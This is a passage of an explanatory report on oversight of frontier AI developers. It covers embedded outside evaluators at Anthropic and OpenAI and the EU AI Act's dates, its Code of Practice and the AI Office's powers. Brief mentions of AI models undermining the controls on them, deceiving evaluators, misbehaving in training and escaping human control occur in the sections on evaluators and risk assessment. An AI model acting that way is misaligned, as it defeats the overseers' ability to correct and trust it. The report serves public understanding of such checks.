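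Anthropic had started by mid-October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had received such access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic explained that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious users or competitors. The six team members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. It cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

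An earlier METR review had found a gap between Anthropic's public and private accounts. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

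The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report. It contained examples, missing from the public version, that led them to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report could not have discovered this.

But the reviewers relied solely on a document Anthropic had written and could not check it against the company's systems, so their review was not full verification. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions while the company checked the text.

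METR had much more access for two reviews, published on 5 November, of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A disagreement like this bears directly on whether a company is following its own safety policy.

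Readers can't fully judge who is right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers can therefore tell how much they have to take on trust, but they have to trust METR's judgement as well as Anthropic's word.

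### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced a more limited programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts.
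- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The assessors can publish, within limits. Under Apollo's terms, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research called this freedom to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the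 agreement.

Under the attestation rule, some findings will reach the public only if OpenAI vouches for them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish. Such delays are normal for security flaws, because early publication would help attackers. There is less reason to wait when assessors find that a company has misdescribed its safeguards.

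Goodfire's role is the furthest from an audit. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

### Checks that depend on consent

The advantages of private agreements are speed and depth of access. Anthropic had outsiders in its offices about a month after making a public pledge, while Congress was still debating what to require. OpenAI's assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, and can question the engineers who built them. No scorecard based on public documents covers any of this. The EU's AI Office can compel access to a model, but American law gives no agency a comparable general power.

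The main objection is that the company can take the access away. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR lacks the staff and independence for the job. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

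METR's later reviews partly answer the point about independence, since they contain conclusions that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed, but they don't address the point about authority. Expelling evaluators would attract attention, which may deter a company from doing it, but the company could achieve the same result more quietly by narrowing the terms when an agreement came up for renewal.

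Something similar may already have happened at OpenAI. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. OpenAI's November programme instead gives each assessor an agreed task and selected materials. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said this fell far short of the promise. Mowshowitz agreed, although he welcomed the programme and thought it might satisfy the weaker pledge in the White House accord. Altman's promise was voluntary, and the evaluators had no way to hold him to it.

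## When the EU duties and powers apply to a given model

Anthropic and OpenAI can narrow the access they give outside evaluators because they gave it voluntarily. Under the AI Act, a provider has no such choice once both its duties and the Commission's powers apply to a model. The duties began a year before the powers, and the date the duties apply to a given model depends on when that model first reached the EU market. Anyone judging a provider therefore has to check which rules applied to the model at the time.

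### The dates in Articles 111 and 113

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its rules started later. Article 113 sets the starting dates, and Article 111 gives extra time for some systems and models that were already on the market. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reprints both articles as amended in July 2026. Three dates matter for general-purpose models:

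- On 2 August 2025, the providers' duties began, along with the rules for classifying models with systemic risk.
- On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained its powers to demand information, test models, order changes and impose fines.
- By 2 August 2027, providers must bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

The 2026 date follows indirectly from Article 113, which makes 2 August 2026 the general starting date and then lists the parts of the Act that start earlier. The list includes the chapter on general-purpose models and the chapter on penalties, except for Article 101, which lets the Commission fine the providers of these models. The investigative powers are in a chapter that isn't on the list, so they started on the general date too.

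The European Commission had one power from the beginning, because the chapter that covers classification took effect in 2025. From then on, it could designate a model as having systemic risk or reject a provider's arguments against that status, as its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

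### How to date a duty

1. Identify the model by its large pre-training run, the main stage of training, which gives a model its general abilities.
2. Find the day when the model first became available on the EU market.
3. If that day was before 2 August 2025, the provider has until 2 August 2027 to comply. Otherwise, the duties apply from the day of release.
4. If the provider has breached a duty, check whether the breach continued on or after 2 August 2026, when fines became possible.

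A launch in the United States doesn't count for the second step. If a model came out there in June 2025 but in the EU only in September, its provider gets no extension to 2027. The European Commission counts a model's first release in the EU, whether as a download or through a chatbot, a mobile app or an interface for other companies' software. It also counts a company's internal use of a model if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU.

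The duty to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk can start well before release. Companies plan their computing needs in advance, so the Commission expects a provider to estimate the total computing a model will need before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two-week deadline starts then. The Commission expected notifications by 16 August 2025 for models due for release after 2 August 2025 that companies had already trained, were training or were planning to train on that date.

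### The year without sanctions

The EU brought the duties forward because general-purpose models were developing and spreading quickly, according to *Early application of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2025), which cites Recital 179. Some companies and other stakeholders wanted the EU to "stop the clock", but the Commission kept to the dates, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

Delaying fines until 2026 gave providers time to adapt. The European Commission acknowledged that some providers might not be able to carry out every measure immediately, and that outside evaluators were still developing their methods. It invited providers who expected difficulties to tell the AI Office how and when they would comply, and promised particular consideration for companies that had never released a model with systemic risk in the EU.

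The Commission needed the time as well. It says the AI Office spent the year receiving information from providers, holding "technical compliance dialogues" about how they assessed and reduced systemic risks, and building the structures and skills it would need to use its powers. The 60-member scientific panel had only recently held its first meeting when the Commission announced the start of enforcement in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The detailed rules for testing models and conducting fining proceedings entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers did, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

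During that year the AI Office depended on providers' cooperation, but the providers already had legal duties and knew when the Commission could start enforcing them.

### Can the Commission fine a provider for that year?

Suppose a provider released a model in November 2025 without the required public summary of its training content, and published the summary in May 2026. The provider would have broken the law for six months, but it would have stopped before the Commission had the power to fine any provider.

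The Act arguably allows fines for infringements before August 2026. The duty was binding throughout, and the provider could have read in the 2024 text that fines were coming. Article 101 allows fines for infringements of the Act without limiting them to those after August 2026. The European Commission also stresses that the duties applied in the first year despite the lack of enforcement.

The case against is stronger. Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits a heavier penalty than the one that applied when the offence was committed, and the EU courts have applied this principle to competition fines, which are similar. In May 2026 the Act provided no fine for a missing summary, because Article 113 had postponed Article 101 itself, not only the procedure for using it. The Commission's plan fits this reading. From 2 August 2026 it intends to fine providers "who are not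 fully compliant on that date", which would exclude a provider that had corrected the omission in May.

If the summary was still missing on 2 August 2026, the provider was breaking the law when fines were available, so the Commission can penalise the breach from that date without applying the rule retroactively. It is less clear whether the Commission could set a higher fine because the breach had already lasted nine months. Article 101 makes duration relevant to the amount, but counting the earlier months would raise the same objection under the Charter. The Commission could more safely use those months as evidence that the provider knew about the breach and let it continue.

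The Commission can also ask about the first year, even if it can't punish everything that happened in it. *Article 91*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, lets it request the documentation that the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. For example, a test report from December 2025 may show whether a provider's current safeguards are adequate. A provider that gives a misleading answer now commits a new infringement, even if the answer describes old events.

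### Three models

If a company used 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model, the Act presumes that the model has systemic risk. But if the company first offered the model in the EU on 15 April 2025, it has until 2 August 2027 to meet its duties. If it has not published a summary of the training content by December 2026, it has not yet missed a deadline.

The company may not have to rebuild the model by 2027. The European Commission doesn't require providers of these older models to retrain them or make them unlearn data if this is impossible for past actions, if information about the training data is missing, or if retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. The provider must disclose and justify such gaps in its copyright policy and its summary of training content. An incomplete summary may therefore still satisfy the Commission after August 2027.

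The company releases a second model, from a new pre-training run of similar size, on 20 November 2025, and the duties apply from that day. The summary of training content was due by release, and if the company trains the model further, it must update the summary at least every six months, or sooner after a significant change, according to Paul, Weiss. Because the company was already planning the model in August 2025, the Commission expected the company to notify it by mid-August, three months before the model's release.

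Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office could discuss this model with the company but could not compel it to do anything. The Office now has its full powers over the model, and the company can no longer use the first year as an excuse for missing documents.

In March 2026 the company releases an improved version of the April model under a new name. Whether the duties apply immediately depends on how the company made it. The European Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run and to include everything the same provider later does to that model. If the company only trained the April model further, the new version is legally the same model and keeps the 2027 deadline. If the company started again with a new large pre-training run, it has made a new model, and the duties apply from March 2026.

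The guidelines also contain a test based on computing power for companies that modify another company's model. Such a company generally becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, in this case 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If it can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that the test doesn't apply to the original developer. That developer could use far more than a third of the original compute on changes, and the result could still count as the same model.

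This is generous to the original developer. Companies now do much of their work on a model after pre-training, and a version released in 2026 might be much more capable, and more dangerous, than the one Europeans first used in 2025. Two texts could support a stricter reading. Recital 97 of the Act says developers may modify or fine-tune models "into new models", and the EU's general guide to product rules says a major overhaul can create a new product. The Commission relies on both when discussing changes by other companies, and a court might apply them to the original provider as well.

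The Commission treats successive versions as one model because providers change their models constantly, and a rule that made each substantial update a new model would be hard to apply. This also prevents a provider from dividing its responsibilities between versions, because the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply throughout the model's life. For models released before August 2025, though, this approach can delay those duties until 2027.

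The rule is also hard for outsiders to check. A new name or version number doesn't show whether a model comes from a new pre-training run, and companies often don't disclose which run they used. A later knowledge cut-off only suggests a new run, since further training can also add recent information. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises providers to determine which of their models benefit from the extension and document why. Until the AI Office asks for that analysis, a company's claim that its 2026 release counts as an old model is another self-attestation.

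### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Commission's powers began six days later. The Omnibus's best-known change delays the rules for high-risk AI systems. These are systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as choosing job applicants, and safety components in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities as the reason for the delay.

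| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models released from 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers and fines for general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models released earlier | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
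| Machine-readable marking by systems released before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The dates for general-purpose models and high-risk systems are easy to confuse because they used to coincide. Before the Omnibus, the Commission's powers over general-purpose models and most high-risk duties were both due to start on 2 August 2026, and both areas had another deadline on 2 August 2027. The Omnibus moved only the high-risk dates.

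Some recent papers still use the old dates. *LAAF* (2026), a proposal for assigning responsibility in applications built on language models, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the Annex III duties. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), written in October, also lists high-risk requirements among the rules that began that day and gives 2027 as the start for systems in regulated products. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the amended dates. The opposite mistake would be to assume that the EU has postponed the whole AI Act and that providers of general-purpose models have until December 2027.

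The Act also treats older high-risk systems and older general-purpose models differently. A high-risk system that was on the market before the new starting date for its rules generally falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A general-purpose model placed on the market before August 2025 must comply by August 2027 even if nobody changes it.

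The Omnibus also widened the AI Office's role in supervising AI systems. The original Article 75 already let the Office monitor a system built on a model from the same provider. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 75* makes the Office solely responsible for supervising such systems and enforcing the Act against them, even if the model comes from another company in the same group.

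National authorities supervise some systems even when the same group provides both the model and the system. These include systems in products covered by Annex I, systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. National authorities also generally supervise a system that one company builds on an unrelated company's model, such as a retailer's assistant that runs on an OpenAI model. If a national authority has good reason to suspect a breach in a system that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the Office to act, and the Office must reply within four months.

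A chatbot and the model inside it can therefore have the same supervisor but different deadlines. If the company in the example uses its April 2025 model in its own chatbot, the AI Office supervises both. The company has until August 2027 to meet its duties for the model, but since 2 August 2026 it has had to make sure users know they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious. Since 2 December it has also had to mark the chatbot's output in a form that machines can detect.

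## How a provider shows compliance: the Code of Practice and the alternatives

Once the AI Act's duties apply to a model, its provider must be able to show that it meets them. The Act lets a provider do this by following a code of practice, following a harmonised standard, or devising its own measures and convincing the Commission that they are adequate. Most of the leading American developers have chosen to follow a code of practice. No harmonised standard exists yet for general-purpose models.

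### The legal effect of the Code

Under the European Commission's current text of Article 53(4), a provider may rely on a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard is available. Article 55(2), as reprinted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies the same rule to the extra duties for models with systemic risk.

A harmonised standard has a stronger effect than a code of practice because complying with the standard gives a provider a presumption of conformity for the duties it covers. The authorities then have to prove that the provider broke the law. The European Commission describes this presumption as unique to harmonised standards, and recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus confirms that codes of practice do not give one.

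Suppose the AI Office doubts whether a provider has properly tested its model's ability to help with cyberattacks. If the provider has followed a harmonised standard on testing, the Office must show that the tests fell short of the Act. If the provider has followed the Code of Practice instead, it can present that as evidence, but the Office can still find the evidence insufficient. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes the caveat that following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

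The Code is the only official guide to compliance so far, but signing it doesn't protect a provider from a finding that it broke the law, even though Paul, Weiss called it the only safe harbour that exists. The Commission would still find it awkward to fine a company for doing exactly what the Code recommends, because the company could argue that it was entitled to rely on the Code's official endorsement.

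The Code also creates no legal duties of its own, as Paul, Weiss noted when the Code came out. The Commission can fine a signatory only if it finds a breach of the Act itself, although a broken commitment may be good evidence of one.

### How the EU endorsed the Code

Independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,400 stakeholders, according to Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the deadline in Article 56. On 1 August, the day before the duties began, the Commission issued an opinion that the Code adequately covers Articles 53 and 55, as reported in CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The AI Board, which represents the member states, also found it adequate.

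The Commission assessed the text of the Code and concluded that a provider could meet its duties by following it. It did not conclude that any particular company was doing so, so a company is wrong to describe its safety practices as EU-approved on the basis of having signed the Code.

Under the original Article 56, the Commission could also approve a code through an implementing act, a binding legal measure that would give the code "general validity" throughout the EU. The Act did not explain what this would mean for companies that had not signed. The Commission endorsed the Code only through its opinion and did not use this power. The Digital Omnibus removed the power in July 2026, on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect and don't need an implementing act. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 56* still prints the deleted sentence below the new text, so readers could easily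 assume that the power still exists.

The deletion left the EU without a procedure for approving codes, but Article 53(4) of the Act still refers to providers that do not follow an "approved" code. Recital 41 resolves this by stating that providers should be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. Recitals aren't binding law, but courts use them to interpret unclear provisions.

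If the Commission decides that the Code is inadequate, it can adopt an implementing act with common rules for carrying out Articles 53 and 55. Those rules would apply to companies whether or not they had signed the Code.

### Where the harmonised standards stand

Article 40 of the Act (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*) extends the presumption of conformity to general-purpose models that follow a harmonised standard, but only once the EU has published a reference to that standard in its Official Journal. No such standard exists for these models.

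The two main European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are behind schedule on standards for high-risk AI systems. In October 2025 they agreed on exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). One measure was to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. They adopted a standard on quality management, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. The Commission still has to check that an adopted standard matches the law before the standard can give a presumption of conformity.

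MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission has put off starting work on standards for general-purpose models because it wants to test the Code first. One reason to wait is that methods for testing the most capable models change quickly, while a standard takes years to write. But the delay means that every provider, whether or not it has signed the Code, still has to persuade the Commission that it complies.

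A developer may advertise that it follows EN 18286 or ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Following either standard could be useful evidence of how the company is run, but it doesn't give the company a presumption of conformity with Articles 53 and 55.

### The transparency and copyright chapters

The Code's three chapters contain 12 commitments: one on transparency, one on copyright, and ten on safety and security. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models.

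A signatory of the transparency chapter fills in a Model Documentation Form for each model. The form covers details such as the model's design, the origin of its training data, and the computing power and energy used in training. It also shows which information is for the AI Office, for national authorities or for companies that build on the model. The provider must keep the form up to date and retain old versions for ten years after the model's release.

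Companies building on the model can get their part of the documentation from the provider, and if they ask for more information, they can normally get it within 14 days. The AI Office gets its part only on request. Until then, it is possible that nobody outside the company has read the provider's answers to the Office's questions. The chapter encourages providers to consider publishing the information but does not require them to.

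The copyright chapter calls for signatories to have a written copyright policy. When they collect training material from the web, they must not get around paywalls or similar technical barriers, and they must exclude sites that the authorities recognise as persistent, large-scale infringers. They must also obey robots.txt, a file that specifies what automated crawlers may collect from a website. They must reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works, and they must give rightholders a contact point for complaints.

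Outsiders can check some of this themselves. A newspaper's server logs show which crawlers visited and which pages they took, so the newspaper can compare a provider's claim to obey robots.txt with evidence the provider doesn't control. This works only if the crawler identifies itself accurately. The logs also don't show whether the provider got the same articles from a data set that someone else compiled.

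Signing these chapters does not replace the public summary of training content that Article 53 requires.

### The safety and security chapter

This chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described it as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. Its commitments cover a model from early development until after its release, and most of them require the provider to produce written documentation.

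The provider starts with a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. The Code, as reprinted in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires the framework to define risk tiers, explain which risks the provider will accept, and describe the safeguards for each tier. The framework must also estimate when the provider will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far.

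The provider must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. If a provider notifies the Commission on 1 September and plans to release the model on 1 October, the four weeks run until 29 September, but it must confirm the framework by 17 September to meet the two-week requirement. The AI Office then gets an unredacted copy within five business days. The provider can proceed without the AI Office's approval of the framework.

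METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample of such a document for an imaginary developer. It draws mainly on this chapter but also on California's SB 53, so a company may be able to use one framework for both. In that case, California's attorney general could also sue the company for failing to follow its framework.

**Risk assessment.** Before release, the provider has to identify the systemic risks of its model, analyse each one, and decide whether they are acceptable. It must always assess four risks, and look for others: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. If a risk is not acceptable, the provider has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and may not release the model in the meantime.

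The provider makes all these decisions, including what is acceptable. The Code limits its freedom by requiring it to justify the tiers it chooses and, in most cases, to use methods that are at least state of the art. Between full assessments, the provider also runs lighter tests at trigger points it sets in advance, such as a certain amount of training compute.

The same chapter covers protecting the model from theft. The provider states which kinds of attackers it intends to withstand, including insiders, and chooses security measures to match. A model is exempt from this part if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

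The Code goes further than Article 55 by requiring signatories to let qualified, independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks before release. Signatories can skip this if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if they looked for suitable evaluators early enough and found none. In either case, they have to justify the omission.

The provider appoints the evaluators, so this still falls short of an audit. Evaluators should also get free access to the model after its release, including versions with fewer safeguards, and signatories promise not to sue them for testing in good faith.

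**The Model Report.** The provider compiles the results in a Safety and Security Model Report, which explains how the provider assessed the risks and why it decided to release the model. The report must include or link to any available reports by the external evaluators, so the AI Office can read some findings in the evaluators' own words, whereas readers of an ordinary model card often get only the developer's summary.

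The provider sends the report to the AI Office by the day of release. It can take up to 15 more business days to send the full version if it is acting in good faith and sends an interim version. It must update the report when it has reason to think the report's conclusions no longer hold, and generally at least every six months for its most capable models. Like the framework, the report requires no approval.

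The public may get much less, because signatories publish summaries of the framework and the report only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may also leave out commercially sensitive information and details that would weaken their safeguards if published.

**Incident reports.** After a serious incident, the provider has to send the AI Office a first report within a fixed time:

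- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The provider then reports every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and submits a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These limits are more precise than the Act's "without undue delay". However, the law firm Latham & Watkins pointed out that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting unclear. To know whether it must report a harm, a provider has to judge whether its model contributed to it, which may be hard when a criminal has used several tools. To make reporting easier, the Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

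| Step | Who writes it | Who sees it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Provider | AI Office; public summary if necessary | AI Office may examine it; no approval needed |
| Risk assessment | Provider | AI Office, through the Model Report | Provider's staff and external evaluators |
| External evaluation | Evaluators the provider appoints | Provider; AI Office if a report is available | AI Office may compare it with the provider's account |
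| Model Report | Provider | AI Office; public summary if necessary | AI Office may examine it; no approval needed |
| Incident report | Provider | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | AI Office may follow it up |

The Code specifies when providers should send documents to the AI Office, but not when the Office should check them or how closely.

### Who has signed

On 1 August 2025 the Commission announced that 26 companies were among the first to sign, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. By 9 September 2026 the list in European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 companies that had signed the whole Code:

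- **American and Canadian developers:** Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and Writer.
- **Others, most of them European:** AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, Linagora, Mistral AI, Open Hippo and Pleias.

Another company, xAI, had signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission does not explain on the page why the list is shorter than the original. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, three of the best-known Chinese developers, were not on the list in September. Companies can sign at any time, so anyone relying on a signature should check the current list.

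Seven of the 16 companies that made the 2023 commitments had also signed the whole Code: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. The nine that had not were Adobe, Apple, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. A company that does not place a general-purpose model on the EU market has no duties for the Code to cover, so not signing doesn't show that a company is avoiding the rules.

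The list also doesn't show which providers are following the safety and security chapter. Under Article 56, a provider without a systemic-risk model can limit its participation to the duties in Article 53 unless it explicitly chooses to join the full code. The experts who wrote the chapter assumed only about five to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. So if a small company is on the list, that may mean little more than that it fills in the documentation form and has a copyright policy.

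### Signing one chapter or none

In July 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it supported the code's safety and security chapter but called the copyright provisions an overreach. It must still meet the duties in Article 53. The European Commission states that xAI must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by "alternative adequate means", the phrase the Act uses for providers that follow neither a code nor a standard.

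Meta refused the whole Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, argued that month that the Code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that went far beyond the AI Act. He had a point about external evaluation, which the Act does not explicitly require. But Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation, and the drafters could reply that this now includes outside testing. The Act allows Meta to argue to the Commission that it can comply without outside testers.

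The Commission's guidelines use the Code as the point of comparison even for providers that have not signed it. They suggest that these providers carry out a gap analysis, which compares their own measures with those in the Code and explains how they meet the law where the measures differ.

Outsiders can attempt part of this analysis. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared several companies' safety frameworks, including those of Meta and xAI, with the Code's measures on risk governance. Meta's framework of July 2025, for example, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not loss of control or harmful manipulation, which the Code also requires signatories to assess. For a model with systemic risk, Meta would have had to show the Commission that it assessed these two risks in some other way or that they did not arise. Meta doesn't have to publish its answer, and the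 extension to 2027 covers its older models.

### What signatories get in return

When the European Commission published the Code, it promised signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. According to the guidelines, signatories will also benefit from greater trust, and the Commission will focus on whether they follow the Code. Signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the Code consistently, which gives them a regular chance to hear how the Office interprets it.

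Companies that haven't signed the Code should expect more formal requests for information and more requests for access to their models. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, adds that they will have to provide more detailed information. He argues that if the Office visibly treats signatories and non-signatories differently, other companies will have a real reason to sign, and that Meta in particular will have to choose between the Code and heavier scrutiny.

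If refusing to sign a code brings more demands from the regulator, it is fair to ask how voluntary the code is. The Commission's reason is that signatories send their frameworks and Model Reports without being asked, so the Office knows less about other companies and has more questions for them. That justifies extra requests until a company has explained how it complies, but not continued questioning after it has submitted a thorough gap analysis. The Act does not allow the Commission to fine a company for declining to sign.

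Signing can also affect the size of a fine. *Article 101* of the AI Act requires the Commission to take account of commitments that a provider has made in a code of practice. The guidelines describe commitments that a provider has carried out as a possible mitigating factor, so a signature alone should not reduce the fine.

Signing the Code could also count against a provider. The Commission can fine providers only for intentional or negligent infringements, and a company that promised to assess a particular risk and then ignored it would struggle to claim that it didn't know what the law required. That argument would not apply in the same form to Meta, which did not sign, although Meta could hardly claim to be unaware of the Code.

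### Is the Code self-attestation in legal form?

A sceptic can call the safety and security chapter a more elaborate version of the 2023 commitments. The provider sets the risk tiers, chooses the tests, appoints the outside evaluators, decides whether the risk is acceptable and writes the report. That report is self-attestation until someone independent checks it. The public may also see less than companies promised in commitment 6 of the 2023 text.

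Defenders of the Code can reply that lying is now riskier. The AI Office can investigate what a provider tells it, and the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. No authority had this power over statements made under the 2023 commitments. Unlike the FTC, the Commission doesn't have to show that a false claim mattered to consumers.

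The wording of Article 101 leaves some doubt about how far this power reaches. The ban on misleading information appears in the same point as the duty to answer a formal request under Article 91, so a provider could argue that the ban covers only answers to such requests, not a Model Report it sent because it had signed the Code. The Commission could reply that the ban is worded generally, or it could treat a false report as evidence that the provider had broken Article 55 itself.

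The AI Office can avoid the dispute by formally requesting the same report, or by asking the provider to confirm its contents. If the provider repeats the false statement, the fine clearly applies. Either step takes little effort, and a provider that knows the Office may take it has a reason to be accurate the first time.

The Code also makes false statements easier to identify because it requires more specific statements than "We take security seriously", which is almost impossible to disprove. A signatory has to name the attackers it protects its model against, record which tests it ran and, if it used no outside evaluators, explain why. The AI Office can compare those statements with test logs and emails, and signatories have to keep the relevant documentation for at least ten years.

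This argument works much better for facts than for judgements. If a provider reports running 40 tests but ran only ten, the statement is false. If it sincerely decides that a 5% chance of a model helping with a serious cyberattack is acceptable, the AI Office may think the decision reckless, but the provider has not misled anyone. The Office would have to show that the provider had failed to assess or reduce the risk as Article 55 requires, and the provider could defend its decision by citing the risk tiers it had set for itself.

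How well a threat of punishment works also depends on the chance of discovery, and checking long technical reports takes experts. In the statement they issued with the chapter, its chairs and vice-chairs supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They also warned that hundreds of models could pass the systemic-risk threshold within a few years unless the Commission narrowed its scope. With too few staff, the Office might catch contradictions between documents but miss a report that was consistent and wrong. To find such errors, it would need evidence from outside the report, above all from its own tests of the model.

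## How the AI Office obtains information and tests a model

Under Articles 88 to 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can question a provider informally, demand documents and answers, and test the model.

### What can start an inquiry

The AI Office can ask questions without first suspecting a breach. Article 89, reprinted on ai-act-law.eu, lets it take the actions needed to monitor providers' compliance, including their adherence to approved codes of practice. For signatories of the Code of Practice, it can start with the frameworks and Model Reports they submit. National authorities that supervise AI systems can also ask the Office to investigate, as the European Commission explains in recital 162.

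**Downstream providers.** A downstream provider, meaning a company that builds an AI system on a general-purpose model, has a formal right to complain. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) covers suspected breaches of Articles 53 to 55. The company explains why it qualifies, sets out the facts and emails a signed form. The Commission promises to examine the complaint but gives no deadline.

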